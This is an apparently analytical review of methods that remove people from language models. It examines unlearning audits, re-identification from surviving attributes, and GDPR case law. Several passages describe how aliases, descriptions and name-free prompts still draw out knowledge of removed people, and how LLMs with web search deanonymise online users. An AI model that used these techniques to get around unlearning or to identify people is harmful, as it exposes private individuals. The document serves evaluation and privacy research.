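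The published prompt templates all contain the person's name, so the direction may represent the name more than the person. In the January version, activations for one target separated almost perfectly from the others by layer 2, but poorly in layers 0 and 1. Layer 2 is close to where Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 7B starts combining tokens into words. A direction that responded only to the tokens of "Eminem" would separate the prompts just as well. Comparing Eminem with other musicians doesn't rule this out, because their prompts contain different names. Testing whether the effect carries over to "Slim Shady" requires questions without the name.

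### The other four methods

Opt-Out is ordinary NPO training with an added penalty on changes to the weights. The remaining three methods come from work that tested them mostly on invented people or companies.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that NPO forgets less effectively because it compares each answer's probability with its probability in the original model. Their method, SimNPO, drops the comparison. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the loss as

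$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\,\bar{\ell}_\theta(y|x)-\gamma\right)\right],$$

where $\bar{\ell}_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer to be forgotten and $\gamma$ is a constant. The loss approaches zero as the answer becomes improbable, so the training pressure fades, as it does in NPO.

ReGLU (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026, *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*) trains LoRA weights from a starting point based on the model's activations. It calculates how strongly the activations extend in each direction on the forget set and on the retain set, then starts the update in directions that are strong for the forget set and weak for the retain set. During training, a penalty keeps the update at right angles to the main directions of the retain set.

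*LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) is meant to make the model reply that it can't answer. The method averages the activations on prompts that the model already declines, such as questions about imaginary countries, and subtracts the average for the forget set. It then retrains part of one or a few MLP layers so that forget prompts produce activations shifted by this difference. On PISTOL, a dataset of invented contracts, Shen, Qiu and colleagues report a combined score for forgetting and retention 2.9 to 11.7 times better than other methods' scores.

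### Names in the answers and signs before them

Mahmood and colleagues first tested the models with prompts that included the person's name. Their subject mention rate is the share of replies that contain the name. To detect knowledge that the model doesn't express, they also used a ratio called EL10. This is the total probability of up to ten words associated with the person over the first ten steps of the reply, divided by the same total for the original model. If there were too few suitable words, they added pieces of the name. The table also gives the change in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

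| Method | Replies with the name | EL10 | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-Out | 50.0% | 1.62 | +1.3% |
| SimNPO | 72.7% | 0.82 | +1.2% |
| ReGLU | 1.5% | 13.13 | +51.3% |
| LUNAR | 56.1% | 7.57 | +32.8% |
| ERUF | 1.1% | 0.05 | −0.5% |

Mahmood and colleagues describe EL10 as a proxy for internal activation, but they calculate it from the probabilities of output tokens. A low value shows that the model is unlikely to produce those tokens at the start of its reply, but not whether it still builds a representation of the person in its middle layers.

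A different problem with the mention rate is that it counts a refusal as a leak if the refusal repeats the name. Shen and colleagues give an example in which a model edited with LUNAR declines to give a contract's date but names both companies. They consider this a good answer because it shows that the model understood the question. If the model refused a question about Beyoncé in the same style, the audit would count the reply as a mention of her.

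### Four ways to leave out the name

For the name-free prompts, Mahmood and colleagues used aliases, descriptions, associations and placeholders:

| Type | What replaces the name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alias-only | A nickname, stage name or shortened name | Trivia clues for "T. Swift" |
| Descriptor-only | A public description | The music category of a South Asian vocalist known for romantic Bollywood songs |
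| Relation-clue | Works, collaborators or other associations | Facts that would solve a quiz clue about a Detroit rapper linked to Slim Shady |
| Masked-name | A placeholder with some context | Facts that would identify a hidden pop singer with re-recorded albums |

The types overlap, since the relation-clue example also tests whether the model recognises "Slim Shady" as an alias of Eminem. A model could name the music category in the descriptor example without identifying the vocalist as Arijit Singh. None of the four examples requires a particular fact about the person as its answer, as "Where was the author of *The Tin Cartographer* born?" would for Teodora Valmesk.

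The full audit has 1,474 prompts. It also includes direct requests for a profile of the person, requests in other languages, simulated conversations and prompts that press the model to answer.

### How the audit counts a recovery

A reply counts as a recovery if it meets any of three conditions:

$$A = 1 \quad\text{or}\quad K \ge 0.15 \quad\text{or}\quad M \ge 0.02.$$

$A$ is 1 if the reply contains the person's name or a known alias. $K$ is the share of the person's keywords that appear in the reply, and $M$ is the probability the model gives to tokens associated with the person during the first eight steps.

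Mahmood and colleagues call the rule intentionally permissive. It makes no exception for an alias that was already in the prompt, so if someone asked about "Dora Quill", the reply "I have no information about Dora Quill" would count as a recovery. This matters most for alias-only prompts. The rule also favours ERUF, whose training penalises the name's tokens and so makes the model less likely to repeat them.

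The keyword condition can also be easy to meet. For a person with ten keywords, two are enough, so if a pop star's list includes "singer" and "album", a vague reply about pop music would pass.

These are the results for alias-only prompts and for the whole audit:

| Model | Alias-only: recovered | All prompts: recovered | All prompts: reply names the person | All prompts: average share of keywords |
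|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 88.9% | 63.9% | 32.0% | 16.5% |
| Opt-Out | 73.9% | 54.4% | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| SimNPO | 87.9% | 74.6% | 36.2% | 21.5% |
| ReGLU | 93.9% | 72.1% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| LUNAR | 69.7% | 70.2% | 34.0% | 16.1% |
| ERUF | 22.5% | 20.2% | 9.5% | 4.6% |

Even before removal, the reply named the person in only 32% of cases, half the recovery rate. The other half of the recoveries came from keywords or token probabilities alone. The 88.9% figure therefore does not mean that Llama correctly identified nearly nine in ten people from an alias.

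The models also can't all have answered the same alias-only prompts. The scores for Opt-Out, SimNPO, ReGLU and LUNAR all correspond to whole numbers of recoveries out of 165, but the original model's 88.9% and ERUF's 22.5% don't. The original model's score fits 80 out of 90, and ERUF's fits 20 out of 89. Comparing ERUF with the original model is therefore fairly safe if their prompts were nearly the same, but ERUF's lead over the other methods is less exact. Different prompts may also help explain why three methods had a higher overall recovery rate than the original model.

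### A gap between the name and the alias

A high alias score shows that the alias bypassed the removal only if the removal works on prompts that use the name. Opt-Out, SimNPO and LUNAR mostly failed even when the prompt used the name. Between 73% and 85% of their replies to direct requests counted as recoveries, so their alias scores mainly reflect the same failure.

ReGLU is the clearest exception. Its recovery rate was 54.5% for direct requests and 93.9% for alias-only prompts. It had also nearly stopped the model from giving the name in the earlier test. A developer who tested only with "Taylor Swift" could conclude that the removal had gone fairly well, even though "T. Swift" still brought out related material.

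It is less clear what the alias brought out. Across the whole audit, ReGLU's recovery rate was 72.1%, but only 9.6% of replies named the person, so at least 62 points came from keywords or token probabilities. ReGLU also badly damaged the model, raising perplexity by half, and some of the keywords may have appeared in poor answers that wouldn't help anyone identify a musician.

That damage raises doubts about the run. Xiao and colleagues considered only versions of their model that kept at least 95% of its original usefulness, and better settings might have changed the result here. Mahmood and colleagues ran all four competing methods themselves and report one condition for each.

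Opt-Out may also have had an unusually weak run. Its replies named the person exactly as often as the original model's on four of the five question types in the published results of another test modelled on RWKU, which had 488 questions about removed people. Choi and colleagues reported much stronger forgetting on the same Llama model. That is partly because they tested it on its training questions, but a model that still names people in 82% of replies to direct requests has hardly changed.

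### Less of the name, or less of the knowledge

ERUF's results are harder to dismiss. In a separate audit of name-free and mixed prompts, Mahmood and colleagues report results for the 750 of 1,415 prompts that every model had completed. On the name-free prompts, ERUF cut the share of replies that named the person from 31.1% to 7.0%, and the average share of keywords from 17.9% to 4.7%. The probability of tokens associated with the person fell from 4.2% to 1.2%. Since the training prompts contained the usual name, some of the effect must have carried over to other ways of referring to the person.

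The removal worked less well for alias prompts than for direct questions. In the test modelled on RWKU, the share of replies naming the person fell from 82.2% to zero for direct questions, but only from 78.6% to 16.1% for alias prompts. Replies that only repeated the alias may again have been counted as naming the person, so the true share after removal could be lower than 16.1%.

The penalty on name tokens may explain part of the success. Like an output filter, it can block the answer "Teodora Valmesk" to a reverse question while still allowing "Tartu". A test that checks the reply for the name would count the blocked answer as forgetting.

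The fall in keywords suggests that ERUF suppressed more than the name. But its training also penalises the original factual replies, and a model that had learned to decline questions about musicians would use few keywords too. In an RWKU check on four people, the model's recall on fill-in-the-blank questions was still 0.60 after removal. The model apparently kept much of the knowledge and could still use it in a question format that the training affected less, as Jin and colleagues had found with refusal training.

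An ablation, in which researchers leave out parts of a method to see what each contributes, could help separate the explanations. The January version includes one for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Replies with the name | EL10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.00% | 0.066 |
| Without the name-token penalty | 3.33% | 0.275 |
| Without the penalty on factual replies | 0.00% | 0.098 |

Without the name-token penalty, EL10 was about four times as high, at 0.275. That doesn't prove the penalty affected the model's knowledge of the facts, because EL10 can also count pieces of the name. The rest of the method also had a substantial effect, since 0.275 is still more than 70% below the original model's score.

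Mahmood and colleagues didn't run the ablation on name-free prompts, so it can't show why descriptions stopped yielding names. A better test would repeat the name-free audit without the penalty and add questions about facts such as birthplaces and album titles. If descriptions again produced names but the questions didn't produce facts, the penalty would explain only the missing names. If both came back, most of the apparent forgetting on those prompts would have depended on the penalty.

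### Models that fell silent

The name-free audit covers only Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models on which ERUF succeeded. Mahmood and colleagues classify results on prompts with the name by mention rate and EL10. A mention rate of at most 5% counts as weakened knowledge if EL10 is below 1 and as obfuscation if EL10 is above 1. A higher mention rate counts as instability.

| Model | Replies with the name | EL10 | Classification |
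|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.00% | 0.020 | Weakened |
| Llama 3B | 0.00% | 3.06 | Obfuscation |
| DeepSeek 3B | 45.6% | 15.39 | Instability |
| Qwen 3B | 0.43% | 1.46 | Obfuscation |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.00% | 6.19 | Obfuscation |
| Qwen 8B | 3.33% | 11.03 | Obfuscation |
| Qwen 14B | 0.52% | 0.035 | Weakened |
| Qwen 32B | 0.08% | 0.024 | Weakened |

Mahmood and colleagues class only the DeepSeek and Qwen models as reasoning models. Among the Qwen models, the 8-billion-parameter version rarely named the person but gave related words 11 times their original probability. Both measures were low in the two larger versions. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that unlearning becomes more stable as these models grow. Three or four sizes from one family are weak evidence for that, especially since Llama 3B, which isn't a reasoning model, also rarely named the person while its EL10 rose.

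A high ratio can also reflect a very small change in probability. In an experiment on removing people in two batches, the original probabilities were below 0.005% for nine of the ten people. Eleven times 0.005% is only 0.055%, which would rarely affect a reply, so EL10 alone can't establish whether Qwen 8B still contained information about the musicians that it didn't give in its replies. Name-free questions would test this more directly, and they would be most useful for the models that stopped answering.

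### Effects on other musicians and other people

Mahmood and colleagues also found that ERUF suppressed related musicians they had not meant to remove. The name-token penalty may contribute, since "Queen" and "Drake" are ordinary words and "Taylor" and "Ed" belong to many other people. A direction learned from a small group of musicians could also capture something they share.

The two-batch experiment shows that the effect isn't limited to music. The first batch was Ariana Grande, Beyoncé, Barack Obama, Muhammad Ali and Stephen Hawking. After their removal, the average mention rate for five people not yet removed fell from 80% to 57%. Angelina Jolie's rate dropped from 83% to 33%, while Taylor Swift's stayed at 83%. Each person's rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six prompts per person, so the individual figures are rough. According to the written summary, the rates for these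 five were already close to zero before their own removal, which doesn't match the individual figures and would mean the first removal did even more damage.

Standard benchmarks can miss this kind of harm. In the January version, most scores changed by less than one point, but accuracy fell by 4.5 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 3.9 points on SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations. Neither benchmark measures whether the model can still answer questions about a musician who was not a target for removal.

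Mahmood and colleagues saved memory by using quantised models, which store each weight in 4 bits, and did not establish that the results hold at full precision. A company that removed a person from a full-precision model would need to repeat the name-free tests on that model, and again on any compressed version it released.

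## Identifying a person from the attributes that remain

A reader may be able to identify Teodora Valmesk without seeing her name if a model still gives enough facts about her. A model that no longer answers questions about Valmesk might, when asked about the small press that published *The Tin Cartographer*, still mention a novelist born in Tartu in 1961 who later taught at a certain music school. The model may have learned these attributes as facts about a publisher, a town and a school, which the removal did not target. The family-relations tests looked for remaining facts that imply a missing fact, and in this case the missing fact is the identity of the person they describe.

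### How many people still match

Whether attributes identify someone depends on how many other people share them. Take a town of 100,000 people where one person in 2,000 is a vet, which makes about 50 vets. If one person in 80 was born in 1974, the expected number of vets born in that year is

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000} \times \frac{1}{80} \approx 0.6.$$

An expected number below one doesn't guarantee that a match is the right person. If a model has described a real vet in the town, at least one match exists, and there could be others. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give formulas for this situation. If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $p$ of matching, the chance that a known match is the only one is

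$$\xi = (1-p)^{n-1},$$

and the chance that someone who picks a matching person at random picks the right one is

$$\kappa = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{np}.$$

For the vet, $p$ is 1 in 160,000, so the chance that nobody else matches, $\xi$, is about 54%, and the chance that a guess among the matches is right, $\kappa$, is about 74%. $\kappa$ is higher because a guess between two people is still right half the time. If the model also gives the vet's sex, and half the vets are women, the guess is right 86% of the time. With only the town and the occupation, it is right 2% of the time. Some attributes need no such calculation. Only one person wrote *The Tin Cartographer*, so a model that mentions the novel's author identifies her to anyone who can look up the title.

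Multiplying the frequencies assumes that occupation and birth year are independent. They aren't, because children and most pensioners don't work as vets. If the 50 vets' birth years are spread evenly over 40 years, the expected number born in 1974 is 1.25, and the guess is right only 57% of the time.

Correlations between attributes can also make someone easier to identify. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) gives the example of a man born in 1954 who lives in the Chicago postcode 60602. Neither detail is unusual, but the area was mainly a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. Sweeney concludes that finding out how common a combination is generally requires counting the people who have it.

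### Postcode, sex and date of birth

Sweeney used summary data from the 1990 US census to estimate how many Americans had a unique combination of place, sex and full date of birth:

| Place given as | Share of people likely to be unique |
|---|---|
| Five-digit postcode | 87% |
| Town or city | 53% |
| County | 18% |

Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 20 dollars. It gave each voter's name, postcode, sex and date of birth. Hospital data without names often included the last three, so anyone with both could link a diagnosis to a voter. There were about 365,000 possible combinations of the three attributes and only 54,805 voters on the list, so many voters had a combination that no one else on it shared.

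In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle repeated Sweeney's calculation with data from the 2000 census and found that 63% of people had a unique combination of postcode, sex and date of birth, compared with Sweeney's 87%.

Rocher and colleagues avoided the independence assumption by fitting a statistical model of how attributes vary together. They used it to revisit Sweeney's best-known match, the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. His postcode, sex and date of birth had a 58% chance of being unique, and her match had a 77% chance of being right. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the match would have had a 99.8% chance of being right. They estimate that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. In their abstract, they extend this figure to all Americans.

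Places a person has visited can be just as revealing. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimate that four known location points would identify 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. They could prove a lower bound of only 22% with four points, and 87% with five.

These results apply to datasets in which each row describes one person. A language model may give the attributes in separate answers and get some of them wrong. If three attributes are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. A wrong birth year can also lead a reader to a different vet, who may never have appeared in the training data.

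### Which attributes survive

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) reports how often attributes could still be recovered after removal from models that process both images and text. These are the average recovery rates over 15 test configurations, counting an attribute as recovered if any route to it worked:

| Attribute | Recovered after removal |
|---|---|
| Gender | 100.0% |
| Medication | 98.7% |
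| Nationality | 82.7% |
| Date of birth | 41.3% |
| Address | 32.0% |
| ID number | 30.7% |

The paper's explanation is that many people share a gender, a medication or a nationality, so training on the people a model should keep still reinforces those answers, even if the link to the removed person has weakened.

Guessing probably accounts for part of the pattern. If gender has two options, a model has an even chance of guessing it correctly, and each route gives it another chance, while a correct guess at an ID number is very unlikely. The attributes most likely to survive are mostly those that narrow the search least. But a date of birth narrows it a great deal, and it survived in two cases out of five. An uncommon medication could also narrow the search considerably, and it is sensitive information in itself.

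### Who completes the identification

The model itself can identify the person by answering "Which vet in this town was born in 1974?" with a name. This is a reverse question with several attributes, so blocking the name may prevent the answer.

A reader can also identify the person by combining the model's answers with other sources. If the model mentions that a clinic employs a vet born in 1974, the reader can search for the clinic's staff page. Blocking the name doesn't prevent this, because the model never has to produce it. The risk then depends on which attributes the model gives and what is available online. The model may add little to the risk if the clinic's website already lists the same details, but a lot if the model supplies a detail that the reader couldn't easily find elsewhere.

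A model with a web-search tool can find the vet's name on a page and repeat it, even if removal has deleted every trace of the vet from the weights. Preventing that would take a filter or a refusal rule that covers search results too.

### Inferring attributes from text

Most studies of what language models can infer about people give the model text to read, so they mainly measure how well it interprets clues. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including location, age, income and place of birth. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that they live in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

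The best model's first guess was correct 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the correct answer 95% of the time. The researchers estimate that the models did the work at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and in 1/240 of the time. Removing personal details with existing anonymisation tools didn't prevent the inferences, because models could still use local expressions and other indirect clues.

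The researchers set the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, so the scores partly measure agreement with human judgement. The models are also long out of date. Staab and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the comments, apart from a few common links and quotations. The clues were in the prompt, so removing one of these Reddit users from a model by name would probably have changed little.

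### From attributes to a name

Inferring that someone is a 47-year-old woman in Melbourne doesn't identify her. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured the next step, matching a profile to a real person or to another account. Precision is the share of a system's guesses that are right. Recall here is the share of people with a possible match whom the system correctly identifies.

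| Task | Where the match could be | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News profile to real identity | Open web | 90% | 67% |
| Interview with a scientist to real identity | Open web | 82% | 27% |
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | About 89,000 accounts | 99% | 45.1% |
| Two halves of a Reddit user's history, a year apart | 10,000 profiles | 99% | About 33% |
| One Reddit user in different film communities | 9,781 profiles | 99% | 2.8% |

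Models with web search carried out the first two tasks. They correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. The interviews came from a partly redacted public dataset, and the models guessed the identities of 11 of the 33 scientists. The researchers had to check these guesses by hand and judged nine of them correct.

The other tasks used a fixed set of candidates. In the LinkedIn test, an older method based on structured data reached only 0.1% recall. In the film test, recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for users who had mentioned one of the same films in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

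Some of these figures are probably higher than they would be for people who try to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers for the test. In the three tasks with fixed candidates, everyone also had a match to find. Let $\pi$ be the share of people who have a match, $t$ the share of those whom the system identifies correctly, and $m$ the share of those for whom it names the wrong candidate. If $f$ is the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway, then

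$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + \pi m + (1-\pi)f}.$$

With invented rates of $t=50\%$, $m=1\%$ and $f=0.5\%$, precision is 98% if everyone has a match but about 50% if only one person in a hundred does. A system can compensate by guessing only when it is more confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could keep 90% precision at about 9% recall even if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

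The researchers couldn't determine how much the models relied on memory. Allowing more reasoning improved the results, which suggests that memory wasn't the only factor, but they suspect that most of the models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit. Removing a person from a model could affect only what it does from memory, so these results can't be used to predict how well the same systems would identify people after removal.

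The researchers also cite a study by Nyffenegger and others in which models re-identified people at high rates on Wikipedia, but even the best models did poorly on anonymised court decisions. This is consistent with Calderon and colleagues' finding that models recall obscure facts less well, though court decisions differ from Wikipedia in many other ways.

### A larger share of fewer leaks

*Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning* (Gu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that unlearning can make code-writing models leak surrounding attributes more often. The researchers invented 500 people with CVs and wrote ten code-completion prompts about each. They trained the removal on 90% of the prompts and tested it on the other 500 prompts. They counted a leak as direct if the reply contained the requested attribute, such as a password, and indirect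 if it contained another attribute of the same person, such as a phone number.

In AIXCoder-7B, the indirect share of leaks rose from 0.51 to as much as 0.62 after unlearning. Gu and colleagues conclude that models become more likely to leak information indirectly. But a share can rise simply because direct leaks fall faster. The researchers publish no separate counts for the two kinds, but multiplying the shares by the overall leak rates gives these estimates for the 500 test prompts:

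| AIXCoder-7B | All leaks | Indirect share | Direct leaks | Indirect leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 116 | 0.51 | 57 | 59 |
| Gradient ascent | 80 | 0.55 | 36 | 44 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 66 | 0.58 | 28 | 38 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 52 | 0.62 | 20 | 32 |

The KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on ordinary code close to those of a reference model. With this penalty, unlearning reduced direct leaks by about 65% and indirect leaks, which reveal attributes the prompt hadn't asked for, by about 46%. By the same calculation, indirect leaks fell for all eight models and all three methods.

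These estimates count each leaking reply once, however many attributes it reveals. In one published example, a request for Oliver Lee's password returns an email address, a phone number, a home address, a website and a short biography, which together count as one leak. The estimates therefore wouldn't show whether unlearning changed the number of attributes in each leaking reply, which matters because combinations of attributes identify people.

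It is also uncertain how many of these replies were real leaks. The people are invented, and Gu and colleagues don't describe training the models on the CVs before unlearning. In the published examples, Oliver Lee lives at 1234 Maple Lane, New York City, in one reply and at 123 Main St, Anytown, in another. The model may have made up plausible details. The prompts also contained the person's name, so the study doesn't test whether anyone could identify a person from the attributes alone.

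### Testing identification after removal

No published study appears to have removed a person from a language model and then measured whether someone could identify that person from the attributes the model still gives. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* comes close, but it tests whether the model itself can identify the person. It reports that a model may fail to give a person's attribute but still answer whose attribute it is, and that some models show the reverse. The ERUF audit also used name-free prompts, but Mahmood and colleagues didn't measure whether a reader could find the right person.

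A test could use an invented town with a register of residents, in which occupations, ages and addresses are correlated as they are in real towns. Some residents would appear in texts about clinics, accidents, schools and books. Researchers would train a model on these texts, remove some of the residents from it by name, and train a second model without any text about those residents. Invented staff lists and local news stories could stand in for the web, so the test would not expose any real person.

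To test whether the model itself can identify residents, the researchers would give it combinations of attributes and let it name a resident or decline. They would measure precision and recall before and after removal, and in the model that never learned about the residents. They should count wrong names separately from refusals, because a wrong name exposes somebody else to suspicion.

To test whether readers can identify the removed residents, researchers would ask the model about clinics and events without mentioning the residents, then give its answers to people who can search the documents. Some of these readers would succeed using the documents alone, so a second group should receive answers from the model that never learned about the residents. The difference in success rates between the groups would show how much the first model's remaining knowledge helps.

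Counting the facts the model has lost would be a poor substitute for this comparison, because some facts help identify a person much more than others. Suppose the model originally gives a vet's town, occupation, birth year and sex, which lets a reader guess correctly 86% of the time under the independence assumption. If removal deletes only the sex, the reader is still right 74% of the time, but if it deletes only the birth year, about 25 people match and the reader is right 4% of the time.

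The size of the town would also affect the results. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with about 89,000. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, propose a two-parameter model for forecasting such changes from small experiments. Researchers could use it to estimate the risk in a city from a test with 1,000 invented residents, but they would first need to check that the forecast holds for attributes produced by a language model.

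## Identification without a name in European data-protection law

European data-protection law also depends on whether a person can be identified, by name or otherwise. Article 4(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, meaning someone who can be identified "directly or indirectly". Its examples of identifiers include names, locations, ID numbers and facts specific to someone's physical, economic, cultural or social identity. If Teodora Valmesk were real, "The author of *The Tin Cartographer* was born in Tartu" would be personal data about her.

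Recital 26, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the regulation's articles, limits this definition. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Cost, time and available technology all matter, so a description can become personal data as searching gets cheaper. Lermen and colleagues' systems, which identified Hacker News users for one to four dollars per profile, didn't exist when legislators wrote the regulation.

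Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure on any of several grounds, for instance that the processing is unlawful or the data are no longer necessary. The exceptions include freedom of expression and information. The right covers all personal data, not just data that a controller has filed under a name. The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, so Wilhelm Wattenbach, the 19th-century historian in the Wikipedia experiments, would have no claim, though member states can make their own rules about dead people's data.

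### An internet address and a press release

In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered data that contained no name. German federal institutions kept records of the internet addresses of people who visited their websites, and Breyer sued to stop them. The addresses were dynamic, meaning an internet provider can give a customer a new one for each connection. The institutions couldn't tell who had used an address, but the provider could.

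The court held that such an address is personal data for the operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's information. One organisation therefore doesn't need to hold everything required for identification. The court also held that a means isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and work that the risk of identification is insignificant.

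The CJEU's *OC v Commission* (2024) is closer to the language-model case because the data were ordinary sentences about a person. In May 2020, the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) published a press release alleging fraud in a research project. It didn't name the lead scientist, but it revealed that she was a young Greek woman with a grant of about €1.1 million from a European research agency. It also mentioned that her father worked at the Greek university that received the money and that she led a network of more than 40 researchers.

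The scientist, whom the court calls OC, sued for damages. The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed her claim in 2022. A German journalist had published her identity on Twitter, but the General Court disregarded this because he was a specialist who already knew about her. In its view, her identification had to result from the press release itself.

The CJEU overturned that judgment in March 2024 after considering two groups of readers. People in OC's field who knew her career could easily recognise her from the combined details. Strangers could use the agency's website, which listed about 70 funded projects based in Greece, with details such as the project manager's name, the host institution and the funding amount. Browsing those entries and searching the web would not take disproportionate effort, particularly since an allegation of fraud gives journalists a reason to investigate.

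OC didn't have to prove that anyone had identified her, because the law requires only that a person be identifiable. The fact that the journalist identified her was not enough by itself to make the press release personal data, so the court still had to examine how readers could have done so.

A random guess among 70 projects would be right about 1.4% of the time, but the court instead considered how much work it would take to find the right entry. Probabilities like those calculated for the vet in the previous section can help with that assessment, but neither judgment sets a threshold below which a risk is insignificant.

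In October 2025, after the case returned to it, the General Court ordered the European Commission to pay OC €50,000, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' case summary, *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment* (2025). Her claim also concerned the presumption of innocence and good administration, so the amount doesn't show how much she would have received for the disclosure of personal data alone.

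### Whose ability to identify counts

Under the relative approach to personal data, the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that can't identify anyone from it. A commentary on the European Law Blog (2024) argues that *OC v Commission* limits this approach without ruling it out. The CJEU addressed the question directly in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025).

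The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment had a random code, and only the SRB could link the codes to the authors. Pseudonymisation means replacing identities in this way and protecting the information needed to restore them.

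Some participants complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte might receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed. The SRB argued that it had sent Deloitte no personal data, because Deloitte couldn't identify who wrote the comments.

The court accepted part of each side's case. It held that pseudonymised data aren't personal for everyone in all circumstances. They may be anonymous for Deloitte if it can't undo the pseudonymisation or identify who wrote the comments by other means, such as cross-checking. But the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data applied when it collected the comments. The SRB could identify the writers then, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could. The court sent the case back to the General Court to decide a remaining point.

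The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, had warned that a relative approach would let organisations avoid the law by separating names from data before sharing the data. The court replied that when a controller makes impersonal data available to people who can identify someone, the data can become personal for those people and, indirectly, for the controller. The court also noted, in favour of the relative approach, that some duties can't sensibly apply to an organisation that can't tell who its data are about.

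A chatbot developer gives answers to a very large number of people, most of whom can search the web. If those users could identify a vet from an answer about her clinic, the developer probably couldn't defend itself by showing that its own staff don't know who she is. This is an inference, since the court's case concerned coded comments and the earlier case it relied on concerned information about vehicles.

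The developer would also struggle to present name-targeted removal as pseudonymisation. The GDPR's definition requires the controller to protect the information needed to identify the person and to keep it separately. In the vet's case, that information is on the clinic's public staff page.

### A remedy that covers searches on a name

European data-protection law has accepted a remedy that covers only searches on a person's name. In the CJEU's *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), a man objected that searches on his name led to old newspaper notices about the recovery of his debts. The court held that, under certain conditions, a search engine must remove links from the results of a search on someone's name. This duty can apply even if the publisher may lawfully keep the page online.

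The page stays online, and people can still find it by searching for other words. The court focused on names because searching for one gives a structured overview of a person that would otherwise be hard to assemble. According to a summary from the European Audiovisual Observatory, a person's rights generally outweigh both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information through that person's name. The balance can change if, for instance, the person has a role in public life.

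This is the best legal precedent for name-targeted removal. Someone who types "Teodora Valmesk" into a chatbot may receive the kind of overview that concerned the court, and blocking it would remove the easiest way to look her up. A description is less of a threat if only people who already know a lot about her could write it. Removing all facts about her from every kind of answer could also make the model worse at answering questions about literature.

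But Google had linked to a page that a newspaper published, and the newspaper had its own reasons to keep it. Limiting the remedy to searches on a name reduced the harm the search engine added while leaving the newspaper's archive intact. A chatbot developer would have to show that it, too, has a reason to keep the facts available through other questions. The public interest in a novelist might be a reason, but it would be much harder to find one for keeping a pharmacist's private details available.

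A search engine in 2014 returned links for a user to read, whereas a chatbot can answer "Where was the author of *The Tin Cartographer* born?" in one word. It may also be able to collect several facts about her in one reply without using her name. If the remedy is meant to prevent easy profiling, this weakens the case for covering only the name. *Google Spain* also interpreted the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, and the court did not have to decide how erasure applies to model weights.

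### Does a model contain personal data?

German and European regulators have disagreed about whether a model itself contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which argues that storing a language model isn't processing personal data because the model contains none. People's rights would then apply to the training data and to the prompts and answers of a system that uses the model, but not to the model's weights.

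In its strongest form, the argument is that a model, unlike a database, has no entry for each person. Training divides text into tokens and adjusts weights that all kinds of text share. No group of weights can be read as the sentence "Valmesk was born in Tartu". The model calculates the probability of "Tartu" only when it receives a prompt, and it may calculate a high probability for a false birthplace in the same way. Hamburg's regulator also considered extraction attacks and doubted that their success made the stored model personal data, partly because of the effort they require.

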